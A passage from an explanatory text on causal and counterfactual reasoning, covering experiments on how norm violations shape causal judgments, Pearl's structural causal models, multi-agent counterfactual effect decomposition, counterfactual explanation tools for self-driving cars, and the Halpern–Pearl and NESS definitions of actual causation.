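Kominsky and colleagues tested this in three experiments. In the first, a woman finds the left half of a pair of bookends in an antique shop, and her husband, Bill, either buys the right half from a friend or steals it from him. In the second, Suzy and Billy walk into an office at 9 a.m. and set off a motion detector. Suzy is supposed to be there then, while Billy is either allowed to be there or has been ordered to stay away. In the third, no one violates a norm. Alex wins a game through a coin toss and a roll of two dice, and the roll needed to win is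 either almost certain (higher than 2) or very unlikely (higher than 11).

The second and third experiments also varied whether the outcome required both events or only one. If one person is enough to trigger the detector, Suzy would have set it off even if Billy had stayed away, so his violation should make no difference to her rating. The table gives the average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the unchanged factor caused the outcome.

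| Factor rated | What the outcome required | Other factor normal | Other factor abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill's wife | both | 4.78 | 3.02 |
| Suzy | both | 4.11 | 2.46 |
| Suzy | either | 4.62 | 4.53 |
| Coin toss | both | 5.19 | 2.88 |
| Coin toss | either | 4.27 | 4.46 |

The ratings fell only where the theory predicted. Blame probably doesn't explain the bookend result, since owning a pair of bookends is not a bad outcome. When Bill stole, his rating rose by 0.68 while his wife's fell by 1.76, so participants were not simply dividing a fixed amount of causation between them.

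Something similar might happen at the lake. Suppose the stock collapses if two agents together take more than 14 fish. Each is allowed 6, but one takes 6 and the other takes 10. Both catches were necessary for the collapse, but if the second agent had kept to the limit, the total would have been only 12. The theory predicts that people will see the first agent as less of a cause than if both agents had been allowed 8 fish and had taken 8.

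This way of choosing alternatives seems to develop during childhood. Genç and Nyhout (2025), in *The Effect of Moral and Statistical Norm Violations in Children's Counterfactual Reasoning*, told children one of two versions of the pen story and asked what could have happened differently for the teacher to have a pencil. In the version told to 96 children aged 4 to 9, one pupil broke a rule by taking a pencil. The children undid this violation in 58% of answers, and did so more often with age, passing 50% at a little over six years. In the version told to 95 children aged 6 to 11, both pupils were allowed to take pencils, but one of them had always taken a notebook before. The children undid this unusual choice in 43% of answers, and even the oldest group did not do so reliably more than half the time.

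Genç and Nyhout conclude that moral violations shape children's imagination earlier than unusual behaviour does. The 50% mark is a strict test, though, because children could also change the teacher's behaviour, both pupils' behaviour or the supply of pencils. Among answers that changed just one pupil's behaviour, children changed the unusual pupil's 80 times and the other's 13 times, so unusual behaviour also had some influence. When one pupil had broken a rule, they changed the rule-breaker's behaviour 107 times and the other pupil's twice. The study measured which alternatives children imagine, not what they think caused the shortage.

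The baseline depends on more than norms. *Contextual dependence of the Knobe effect* (Houlihan, Xiao and Phillips, 2024) used eight stories about people who pursue their own goals, knowing there will be a side effect but not caring about it. The stories varied in whether the action broke a norm, whether its side effect was good or bad, and what would have happened if the person had done nothing. When inaction would have led to a good result, participants rated people who broke a norm and did harm as especially causal, as earlier studies had found. When inaction would have led to a bad result, the pattern could reverse, with participants giving more causal credit to people who followed a norm and did good. Participants were evidently also comparing the action with doing nothing.

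### Does "cause" mean "responsible"?

Samland and Waldmann (2016) offered a different explanation in *How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences*. They argued that the word "cause" can mean either "produced the outcome" or "is morally responsible for it". On this view, participants who say that Professor Smith caused the problem are answering a question about responsibility, so the experiments show little about how people reason about causes.

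Their evidence came from a story about two gardeners. The owner wants both to use only fertiliser A, because mixing fertilisers could damage the plants. Alex uses A, Benni uses B, and the plants they share dry up. Participants tended to name Benni as the cause when asked about the gardeners, but did not single out fertiliser B in the same way when asked about the chemicals. It also mattered whether Benni chose B deliberately, picked it up by mistake, never heard about the instruction or believed a lie Alex told him. Chemicals can't be morally responsible, and ignorance often reduces responsibility, so both findings fit the ambiguity.

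Phillips and Kominsky (2017) replied with three experiments in *Causation and norms of proper functioning*. They repeated the gardener study but first asked participants whether it was relevant to consider what each gardener, or each chemical, could have done differently. The causal judgments matched the earlier results, and the relevance judgments followed much the same pattern. Participants apparently imagined Benni acting differently without imagining the fertiliser acting differently. A theory based on counterfactuals can therefore explain both of Samland and Waldmann's findings, as long as people can imagine changing one part of an event at a time. This experiment alone doesn't settle the matter, because a participant who takes "cause" to mean "responsible" might also take "could have done differently" as an accusation.

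In the second experiment, an object broke a norm by malfunctioning. A department's vending machine has a lever that should produce erasers but often also gives out a broken pencil. A professor who wants an eraser pulls it, an assistant takes a pencil with another lever, and later a student has no pencil for a test. Participants tended to pick the faulty lever over the working one as the cause, but did not prefer the professor to the assistant. In a version where the levers worked but the professor was not allowed to take pencils, participants tended to pick the professor over the assistant, but did not prefer the professor's lever to the assistant's. People don't hold a lever morally responsible, so the ambiguity of "cause" can't easily explain why participants picked the faulty one.

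In the third experiment, no person or object violated a norm. Some participants had to describe how the professor might not have taken a pencil. Their average agreement that the professor caused the problem was 33 out of 100, compared with 18 for participants who only summarised the story. Imagining that the lever had worked differently raised its rating from 9 to 20. This is the most direct evidence that the alternative people have in mind affects what they call a cause. However, the ratings were low throughout, and each of the three experiments excluded more than a quarter of its participants for failing comprehension questions. Phillips and Kominsky report that the main results hold with looser criteria.

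A newer challenge comes from rules unrelated to the outcome. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) uses a story based on a real accident. At a music festival, Lauren launches coloured powder over the crowd. Nobody knows the powder is flammable. It touches Mark's cigarette, ignites and injures several people. In one version, no rule applies to Mark. In the others, he violates a ban on smoking, a ban on going topless, or a request that everyone wear a green cap to help break a world record.

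All three violations raised Mark's rating as a cause, by 1.01 standard deviations for smoking, 0.63 for going topless and 0.45 for the missing cap. If people imagined Mark obeying the rule about caps, they would still imagine the powder catching fire, so the counterfactual theory doesn't predict the effect. Güver and Kneer conclude that people first want to blame a rule-breaker and then exaggerate his causal role to justify the blame. They acknowledge that Samland and Waldmann's account could also accommodate the result. A defender of the counterfactual theory might answer that any violation draws attention to Mark and so makes people more likely to imagine him not smoking, but this weakens the claim that the norm itself picks the alternative.

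When Güver and Kneer showed a new group of participants versions with and without a violation side by side, the effects of the dress code and the cap practically disappeared (0.09 and −0.04 standard deviations). More than 70% of participants gave Mark and his topless counterpart identical causal ratings. The smoking ban still made a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. Of the three violations, only smoking was necessary for the fire.

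## Computing what would have happened

After choosing a baseline action, someone still has to work out what would have followed from it. A little reasoning was enough for the crash at the snowy junction in which only car 2 braked. Pearl turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure that a computer can follow if someone first writes down how the outcome comes about.

### Three steps

For each variable, a structural causal model contains a noise term with a known probability distribution and an equation that computes the variable from its direct causes and its noise. The noise terms are the only source of randomness, so once they have values, the equations determine every variable.

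At the junction, let U₁ and U₂ be independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. They stand for the grip under each car. If car 1 brakes, it slides when U₁ is below 0.2, and if car 2 brakes, it slides when U₂ is below 0.6. The cars crash if neither stops. In the crash where only car 2 braked, Pearl's method answers "what if car 1 had braked too?" in three steps:

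1. Infer the noise from what happened. Car 2 braked and the cars still collided, so U₂ is below 0.6. Car 1 never braked, so the crash reveals nothing about U₁.
2. Change the action. Replace the equation for car 1's choice with "car 1 brakes" and leave every other equation alone.
3. Recompute the outcome. Car 2 slides again, because U₂ has not changed, so the cars collide if U₁ is below 0.2. The answer is 0.2.

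Pearl calls these steps abduction, action and prediction. Leaving out abduction would give 0.12, the probability of a crash for two braking cars in general. For long traces, a program usually draws many sets of noise values that fit the trace, reruns the equations on each set with the action changed, and counts the outcomes.

The answer depends on how the noise terms are related. Suppose a single patch of ice lies under both cars, so that one random number U decides both slides. Car 1 slides if U is below 0.2, and car 2 slides if U is below 0.6. Each car's own probability of sliding is the same as before, but car 2's slide is now evidence about car 1. Since car 2 slid, U must be between 0 and 0.6. A third of that range is below 0.2, so car 1 would have slid with probability 1/3.

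An investigator could find out which model is right by sending pairs of braking cars through the junction. The cars would crash 12% of the time with separate noise and 20% of the time with shared ice, because any U below 0.2 then makes both slide. Testing one car at a time would not reveal the difference.

### Questions that experiments cannot settle

Sometimes no experiment of this kind is possible. Suppose a driver must pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and long experience shows that half the cars crash whichever side they choose. If a driver passes on the left and crashes, whether they would have crashed on the right depends on whether ice usually covers both sides at once or only one.

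| Where the ice lies | Crash rate on the left | Crash rate on the right | Chance of a crash on the right, given a crash on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the whole road on half the days | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| On each side on half the days, independently | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always on exactly one side, equally often left and right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A mixture of these patterns can produce any answer from 0 to 1. A car can take only one side on each run, so a record of choices and crashes looks the same in every case, even after a million runs with the sides assigned by coin toss. Someone could settle the question by going out to look at the road, because they would learn about the mechanism directly.

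Crash rates limit the answer when they are far from one half. If the crash rate is 90% on each side, at least 80% of runs would end in a crash whichever side the driver took. A driver who crashed on the left would therefore have crashed on the right with probability at least 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. When nobody knows the mechanism, the cautious choice is to report such a range.

Doctors face the same difficulty when they ask whether a patient who died would have lived under another treatment. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, compared the treatments that doctors gave with those that a learned policy recommends. Because an average difference in survival does not show which cases to review, they computed how each recorded patient would have fared under the new policy, so that doctors could review the cases with the largest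 differences. In a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, this exposed dangerous assumptions in a learned policy that looked good on average. But which patients stand out depends partly on how the noise works, which the records do not determine.

### Assumptions that fill the gap

When there are only two outcomes, researchers often assume monotonicity, which means that an action that makes an outcome more likely on average never prevents it in an individual case. In the obstacle example, where both sides are equally dangerous, this implies that a driver who crashed on the left would have crashed on the right with probability 1.

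Monotonicity is a convenient assumption, but it can be badly wrong. In Richens, Beard and Thompson's example, the second treatment raises the recovery rate from 50% to 80% and kills the other 20% of patients. Monotonicity implies that the treatment kills nobody who would have recovered without it, but half of the patients it kills would have recovered.

A counterfactual calculation can go wrong in more ways when there are more than two outcomes. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, a patient in a given condition moves to one of four states, with probabilities that depend on the treatment.

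| Next state | Probability under the actual treatment | Probability under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The patient moved to state 2. A model can divide the range from 0 to 1 into four intervals, one for each state, with lengths equal to the states' probabilities, and let a random number U pick the state. If the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the patient's U lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative treatment, that interval belongs to state 3, so the patient would have moved there. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it belongs to state 4 instead, even though both models reproduce the table exactly.

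The first answer, that the patient would have moved from state 2 to state 3, is strange because the alternative treatment makes state 3 less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such results with a condition called counterfactual stability. A model that satisfies it adds separate random noise to the logarithm of each state's probability, and the state with the highest total occurs. The noise is drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Changing the treatment changes the probabilities but not the noise, so the patient can move from state 2 only to a state that has become more likely relative to state 2. In this example, that is state 4.

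*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) uses a different condition, noise monotonicity. The outcomes must have an order, and increasing the noise must never move the outcome down it. Together with independent noise terms, this is enough to determine every counterfactual. However, both of the end-to-end models above satisfy the condition, each for its own order. Someone therefore has to choose the order, and a poor choice brings back the strange result. Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that a model of this kind fits any observed probabilities, whichever order one chooses, so no one can ever tell from the data that the order is wrong.

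The researchers used a small game to measure how much wrong assumptions about the agents matter. Six agents cross a grid from left to right, moving up, down or straight, and try to finish with two agents on each node. Because the researchers had written the game's equations, they knew the correct answers. Misjudging the agents' chances of acting randomly by up to 0.05 did little harm, but assuming the wrong order of moves could cause large errors. Reversing the correct order did less harm than other wrong orders, as one would expect, because adjacent moves stay adjacent.

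Patients' health has a natural order from worse to better, but it is hard to say whether "up" comes before "straight".

### What the other agents would have done

Computing what would have happened is harder when other agents are involved, because they may respond to the change. Suppose agents A and B share a lake where each may take up to 6 fish a day, and the stock collapses if they take more than 26 fish in total over two days. B's policy is to keep to the limit unless A exceeded it the day before, in which case B takes as many fish as A took that day. On Monday, A takes 10 and B takes 6. On Tuesday, A takes 6 and B takes 10. The total is 32, so the stock collapses.

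Would it have collapsed if A had taken 6 on Monday? There are three ways to treat B.

| What stays the same for B | B's catches | Total for both agents | Collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its actions | 6 and 10 | 28 | yes |
| Its policy | 6 and 6 | 24 | no |
| Only its goals, so it chooses a new policy | perhaps 10 and 10 | 32 | yes |

Holding B's actions fixed isolates the effect of A's catch on the lake, but it has B retaliating against an offence that never happened. Holding B's policy fixed lets B react as it normally would. The last row describes a different situation, in which B knows beforehand that A will be restrained and may take advantage of this. COMA, the training method that compares the value of an agent's action with the average value of its possible actions, holds the other agents' current actions fixed. However, its estimate of future reward includes their later reactions.

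An investigator may also want to know how much of an effect comes through other agents' reactions. Triantafyllou and colleagues study a simulated patient with sepsis. In each round, an AI system recommends a treatment, which a clinician either accepts or overrides. Suppose the treatment fails after the AI recommends C, but according to the model, recommending E would probably have saved the patient. E may be the better treatment, or the clinician might have rejected E and chosen something else that worked, in which case the AI would deserve little credit for the recovery.

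To separate the two, the method first computes what everyone would have done after E. It then keeps the AI's actual actions but has the clinician act as they would have acted after E. Any change from the actual outcome is the clinician-specific effect. At the lake, this means leaving A's Monday catch at 10 and having B take 6 on Tuesday. The total is then 28. It was actually 32, and it would have been 24 if A had been restrained and B had reacted. B's reaction therefore accounts for 4 of the 8 fish that A's restraint would have saved.

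The path-specific effect, an older tool for this, blocks some of the routes from cause to outcome. It can attribute an effect to a clinician who never overrides anything. The new measure avoids this problem, but even perfect experimental data are not enough to calculate it without an assumption such as noise monotonicity.

In simulated runs where treatment failed, the researchers found 9,197 single changes of action that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Many of these changes worked largely through the clinician. Even when the clinician trusted the AI fairly well (0.6 on a scale where 1 means never overriding it), close to 40% of the AI's alternative recommendations had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. The average effect through the clinician fell as trust rose and reached zero at full trust. The true noise model was unknown, so the researchers repeated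 the analysis with five other random orders and found similar patterns.

### Splitting an effect between agents and the environment

The part of the total effect that comes through later actions and the part that comes through the environment may not add up to the whole. Suppose the only outcome that counts is whether the stock collapses. If A still takes 10 on Monday but B reacts as it would have if A had shown restraint, the total taken is 28 and the stock collapses. If A takes 6 but B still takes 10 on Tuesday, the total taken is again 28. Each part is therefore zero, because neither change prevents the collapse alone, but the two changes together do prevent it.

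Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, give a formula that always adds up. It uses the mixed case, in which the original action stays but everyone later acts as they would have after the alternative:

total effect = (mixed − actual) − (mixed − alternative).

The formula always holds because the mixed outcome cancels out. The first bracket is the agents' part. The second is how much the outcome would differ if the changed action had not affected the environment, and subtracting it gives the environment's part. For the number of fish, this gives −8 = −4 − 4. For the collapse, coded as 1, it gives −1 = 0 − 1, which attributes the whole effect to the lake and none to B's reaction.

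But the same algebra also works with a second mixed case, in which A is restrained and B's catches stay as they were, and it then attributes the whole effect to B's reaction. When changes matter only in combination, the formula's answer therefore depends on which change we choose to put first.

In one simulated patient, the clinician accepted the AI's advice at round 10, and the treatment later failed. If the clinician had overridden the advice and given a drug that raises blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the chance of success would have been 82%. The formula attributes 45.6% of this effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards and 54.4% to the patient's condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the agents' part further using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result. They suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted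 the AI's responses should carry only 73.5% of the blame for the decision.

They also tried the method on a grid where two robots deliver coloured objects on instructions from a language model. Crossing certain cells incurs a random penalty, which is smaller for a robot carrying an object of the matching colour. The researchers took a run in which both robots fetched pink objects and computed what would have happened if robot 2 had disobeyed and picked up a green one. The language model would have sent it to the green delivery point. The method attributed the agents' part of the effect entirely to robot 2. Robot 1 got no share because its behaviour would not have changed, and the language model got none because it cannot act on the environment directly.

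That last result follows from the definition and would hold however important the instructions were, because they make no further difference once the method has set what robot 2 does. Finding a bad manager in a team would require another measure.

### Strategies chosen anew

When agents choose their policies in response to one another, changing one agent's policy may change the others'. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends structural causal models to such cases. A structural causal game specifies the equations for the environment but not the agents' decision rules. Those come from an assumption about rationality, usually that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

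In the main example, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring system sees whether the worker has a degree but not the worker's temperament. The worker's payoffs are consistent with a job adding 5 and a degree subtracting 1 for a hard-working worker or 2 for a lazy one. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the system hires everyone without a degree. Since no graduates apply, the system could have any rule for them, including rejecting them all.

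Suppose somebody sends the worker to university. If the firm doesn't know about this when it sets its rule, the worker gets no job and ends up with −1.5 on average, the effect of the degree alone. If the firm knows in advance that every worker will go, a degree carries no information about temperament, so the firm hires them all and the worker gets 3.5 on average. If a publicly known lottery assigns university places, the worker gets 4.25 on average. Hammond and colleagues call a change "post-policy" if agents have already settled on their policies and "pre-policy" if they can still adapt. The question "What if the worker had gone to university?" is ambiguous unless the asker specifies which kind of change is meant.

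Pearl's three steps still apply, with two complications. Several equilibria may fit the observations, so the method carries out the steps for each and returns a set of answers. An analyst can then check whether something holds in every equilibrium. It's also unclear how much the agents' actual policies reveal about the policies they would have had in the changed game. One option is to recompute every policy, and another, in the spirit of Lewis's closest worlds, is to keep those that the change could not have affected. Hammond and colleagues mostly use the first because it is simpler, although it can discard relevant evidence.

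Hammond and colleagues also need an assumption about agents that act at random, and theirs conflicts with noise monotonicity. Suppose a driver brakes nine times in ten in snow and nine times in ten in rain, and fails to brake on a snowy day. Hammond and colleagues treat the driver's choice in each situation as independent, so the probability that the driver would have braked in rain is 0.9. Under noise monotonicity, the same noise applies in both kinds of weather, so the driver would certainly have failed to brake in rain too. Noise monotonicity probably fits a tired driver better, while the independence assumption fits a program that draws a new random number each time.

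### Deviations that others notice

Game theorists usually test whether an agent would gain by deviating, assuming everyone else's strategy stays the same. Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, drop this assumption. Each of their "translucent" players believes that if it changed its strategy, the others might find out and change theirs.

Two firms each decide whether to cooperate with the other or sue it. A firm receives a small reward r if it sues and a large penalty p if it is sued. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma.

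| Payoff to a firm | The other cooperates | The other sues |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | 0 | −p |
| It sues | r | r − p |

A firm gains a reward r by suing, whatever the other firm does. On the usual analysis both therefore sue, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. Suppose a firm expects the other to cooperate, but believes that a plan to sue would leak with probability ε and that the other would then sue too, imposing a penalty p. Cooperating is worth 0 and suing is worth r − εp, so cooperating is better whenever εp > r. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 20, cooperating is better if the leak probability is above 5%.

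The feared response is also credible, because a firm that learns it is about to be sued gains r by suing back and has no cooperation left to protect.

In their formal model, Halpern and Pass borrow the idea of a closest possible world from Stalnaker and Lewis. A function takes a state of the world, a player and an alternative strategy, and gives the state that would result if the player switched to that strategy, after any chain of reactions has ended. A player is rational if, given its beliefs about those states, no switch would leave it better off. If the function always leaves the other players unchanged, the model reduces to the standard theory.

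If the function can be anything, rationality implies much less. The theory excludes a strategy only if its best possible result is worse than the worst result of some alternative, either from the start or after other strategies have been excluded in this way. This is true even when all the players believe in one another's rationality and would still believe in it if they switched strategies. Cooperation survives because its best result, 0, is better than the worst result of suing, r − p. Suing also survives, so the theory shows that cooperation can be rational but does not predict it. Whether a firm cooperates depends on what it believes about leaks. A firm that wrongly believes its board is leaky will cooperate as readily as one whose board really is.

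### Simulating alternatives on the road

Writing equations for every vehicle in traffic is impractical, but engineers often have a simulator that predicts how vehicles will move. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a program that needs only such a simulator to explain a self-driving car's decisions.

In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down, and the car changes lanes. When a passenger asks why, CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 ways events might have unfolded from there. It then looks for features of the other vehicles' behaviour that tend to accompany the lane change, and compares the car's results with and without changing lanes. Its answer is that changing lanes will shorten the journey, because the other vehicle is slower and is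 decelerating. The approach follows Quillien and Lucas's psychological theory that people pick out causes by imagining alternatives and noticing what tends to accompany the outcome.

Unlike Pearl's method, CEMA keeps what happened before the chosen moment but redraws everything afterwards, so it makes no use of later evidence about the noise. At the junction, rewinding to just before the cars braked and simulating two braking cars would give 0.12, not 0.2. This difference matters less for explaining why a car made a choice than for deciding whether another choice would have prevented a particular crash. CEMA also relies on correlations across its simulated worlds, which could be misleading if two vehicles were both reacting to a third.

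CEMA's explanations agreed with those of experts in all four scenarios tested, and it still found the main causes when Gyevnar and colleagues enlarged one scenario to 20 vehicles with 180 features. In a study with 200 participants, CEMA's explanations scored about 3.3 out of 5. The best explanations from an earlier group of ordinary people scored 0.16 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers did not mark which explanations were CEMA's, the gap was 0.22 and statistically significant. Seeing explanations slightly raised participants' trust in self-driving cars, but their trust remained low.

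AXIS, a later system from largely the same group, lets a language model choose which alternatives to simulate. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave the model commands to remove a vehicle, add one, make one act differently, or check what one was doing at a given time. The model can run up to ten rounds of simulation before it writes its final explanation.

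The simulations can correct a plausible but mistaken explanation. Without AXIS, GPT-4.1 explained a lane change like the one above by saying that the other vehicle had moved ahead and created space. With AXIS, it explained that the car was avoiding being slowed down. DeepSeek-V3 cited its tests, in which the car had to slow down when it stayed in its lane and had no need to change lanes when the other vehicle didn't merge.

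The researchers tested five models on ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated the correctness of each explanation from 1 to 5 and used the explanation to predict the car's goal and next action. Each cell gives the result without AXIS and then with it.

| Model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
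| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for every model, but the gains were modest relative to standard errors of 0.22 to 0.34. The comparison also favours AXIS, because its figures come from whichever round's explanation the judge scored highest, and no such selection was made for the models on their own. With no explanation at all, the judge predicted the goal 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time, so several of the explanations helped little with prediction. No people took part in this evaluation, and Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge that the judge sometimes marked explanations down for omitting exact times and distances, which human readers might not mind.

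AXIS did worst when another driver behaved irrationally or when a vehicle was hidden from view. The simulations chosen by the language models seemed to be based on the assumption that everyone obeys the rules of the road, and none included somebody breaking them. That omission is a serious gap in a tool for explaining deviations. Stronger models are now available and may do better, and a user could also require the program to test rule-breaking every time.

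### Questioning the program itself

After a crash, an investigator may want to know what the car would have decided in other circumstances, more than what would have happened on the road. If the car's program is available, they can analyse it directly. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua et al., 2023) presents soid, a tool that translates the program into logical formulas and the car's log into constraints on them. The investigator changes a constraint, such as the other car's position or turn signal, and an automated reasoner works out what the program would do. The investigator can also ask about a range of positions at once, either whether the car might have stopped, meaning that it stops in at least one case, or whether it would have stopped, meaning that it stops in all of them.

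In one example, a self-driving car without right of way enters a junction because another car is signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight on and they collide. The self-driving car's program could be reasonable, reckless, or designed to cause crashes, perhaps for insurance fraud, and each could have produced the same action. The answers to two counterfactual questions distinguish the three programs.

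| Program | Might it have stayed put if the other car's signal had been different? | Would it have waited if it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | yes | no |
| Reckless | no | no |
| Designed to crash | no | yes |

Waiting when it could safely go first suggests that the car is luring the other into its path.

The program's code determines what the car would have done, so Judson and colleagues don't need to guess at the noise in its decisions, as an investigator would with a human driver. However, the reasoning takes a lot of computation and covers only the car's behavior. Working out whether the other driver would have braked still requires a model of that driver.

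## Deciding whether a deviation caused the outcome

Under what lawyers call the but-for test, a deviation caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. An investigator can apply this test if they know what would have happened under the baseline action. The test works in simple cases but can fail when several agents could each have produced the same harm.

### Two ways the simple test fails

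Suppose dumping waste in a river is illegal. Company A dumps 100 kg, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, considers three lethal doses. If it takes 120 kg to kill the fish, each company's dumping passes the but-for test, because the fish would have survived either amount alone. If it takes 80 kg, only A's dumping passes. If it takes 50 kg, neither does, because the fish would have died even if one of the companies had obeyed the law.

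The test also gives the wrong answer when one agent acts as a backup for another. Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without her throw. By this test, Suzy's throw was not a cause, even though her stone shattered the bottle.

A better test would treat the two companies alike when either amount was lethal, but would distinguish Suzy from Billy.

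### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a more refined definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. The 2015 version is still a but-for test, but the investigator may first hold some facts fixed. Billy's stone did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that Suzy had not thrown, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause.

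The formal version uses a structural causal model M and the actual values u of its noise terms. An event X = x, which may involve several variables at once, is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w*, and an alternative value x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ. In words, if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values, φ would not have happened.
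3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions. Without this condition, "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" could be a cause of a fire.

For the stones, let ST and BT mean that Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH that their stones hit the intact bottle, and BS that the bottle shatters. The equations are

SH = ST, BH = BT ∧ ¬SH, BS = SH ∨ BH.

In the actual case, BH is 0 (Billy's stone doesn't hit the bottle) and the other variables are 1. Setting ST to 0 (Suzy doesn't throw) while holding BH at 0 makes BS 0 (the bottle doesn't shatter), so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's stone hits the bottle whatever Billy does, and holding other variables at their actual values cannot change that.

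When the lethal dose in the river is 50 kg, the fish survive only if both companies act differently. The two dumpings together are therefore the cause, and each is part of it. Halpern observes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in this sense. Similarly, when both cars brake and stop at the snowy junction, the two acts of braking are together the cause of the safe outcome.

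The earlier versions also let investigators imagine other variables at values they never took, which led to strange results. Suppose A loads B's gun, B does not fire, and C shoots a prisoner with another gun. Under the 2001 version, A's loading the gun was a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had fired and C had not. The 2005 version fixed this case but not all others. In an election won by 17 votes to 2, it counted the two people who voted for the loser as causes of the victory if there was also a third candidate for whom nobody voted. Neither result follows if investigators may only hold other variables at the values they actually took.

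The definition also assumes that the investigator knows the noise values, which is rarely true. In the crash where car 1 braked but slid and car 2 did not brake, an investigator can conclude only that there is a 0.4 probability that car 2's violation caused the crash, because that is the chance that car 2 would have stopped if it had braked.

### How the choice of variables changes the answer

The definition gives the right answer about Suzy only because the model records whose stone hit. If the model contained only the two throws and the shattering, its equation would be BS = ST ∨ BT. Suzy and Billy would then be in the same position as the two companies, and each throw would be part of the cause.

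The way an investigator describes one violation can affect whether another counts as a cause. At a lethal dose of 80 kg, only A's dumping is a cause, although Halpern notes that the law would typically also treat B as a contributor. If the model instead records A's waste as two loads of 50 kg, B's dumping becomes part of a cause. Removing both B's waste and one of A's loads would have left only 50 kg in the river, and the fish would have survived, while removing either one alone would have left a lethal amount. Two investigators can therefore apply the same definition to the same facts and disagree, so a causal finding should state which variables the model contains.

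### A necessary element of a sufficient set

The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a different test, which Richard Wright later developed. An event is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. This means that some set of events that occurred was enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without this event. At a lethal dose of 50 kg, each company's waste was enough by itself, so each violation is a cause.

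"Enough" is hard to define. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, discusses a case of Wright's in which Paula poisons Victoria's tea, Victoria drinks it, and Sharon shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. Poisoning the tea and drinking it seem to be enough for death, and drinking it alone is not, so the poisoning appears to be a cause. Wright answers that Victoria also had to be alive when the poison took effect. Halpern objects that the first two events are still enough, because Victoria dies whether or not she lives that long. He proposes that a set of events should count as enough only if it remains enough when we add other facts of the case. Once we add the fact that the poison did not kill Victoria, the poisoning and the drinking no longer guarantee her death.

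Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, instead requires a chain of causal laws from the event to the outcome, with all the conditions of each law met. The chain from the poison breaks because Victoria was already dead.

The table compares the tests. In the last case, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has had a change of heart and never poisons it.

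| Case | But-for test | Sufficient-set test | Halpern–Pearl (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| River, lethal dose 80 kg | A only | A only | A only |
| River, lethal dose 50 kg | neither company | each company | both together |
| Stones | neither throw | Suzy's throw | Suzy's throw |
| Antidote without poison | not a cause | a cause of survival | part of a cause |

The antidote guaranteed survival whatever the assassin did, so it is a sufficient set on its own. Most people would still deny that it saved anyone. Under the 2015 definition, the cause is the antidote and the assassin's restraint together.

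One remedy for the sufficient-set test is to require also that the alternative would not have caused the same outcome, but the combined test fails in backup cases. Beckers shows that it amounts to a definition he developed earlier with Joost Vennekens. If Suzy had not thrown, her restraint would have let Billy's stone through, making it a necessary element of a sufficient set for the shattering. The combined test therefore wrongly excludes Suzy's throw as a cause. Beckers avoids this by weakening the added requirement.

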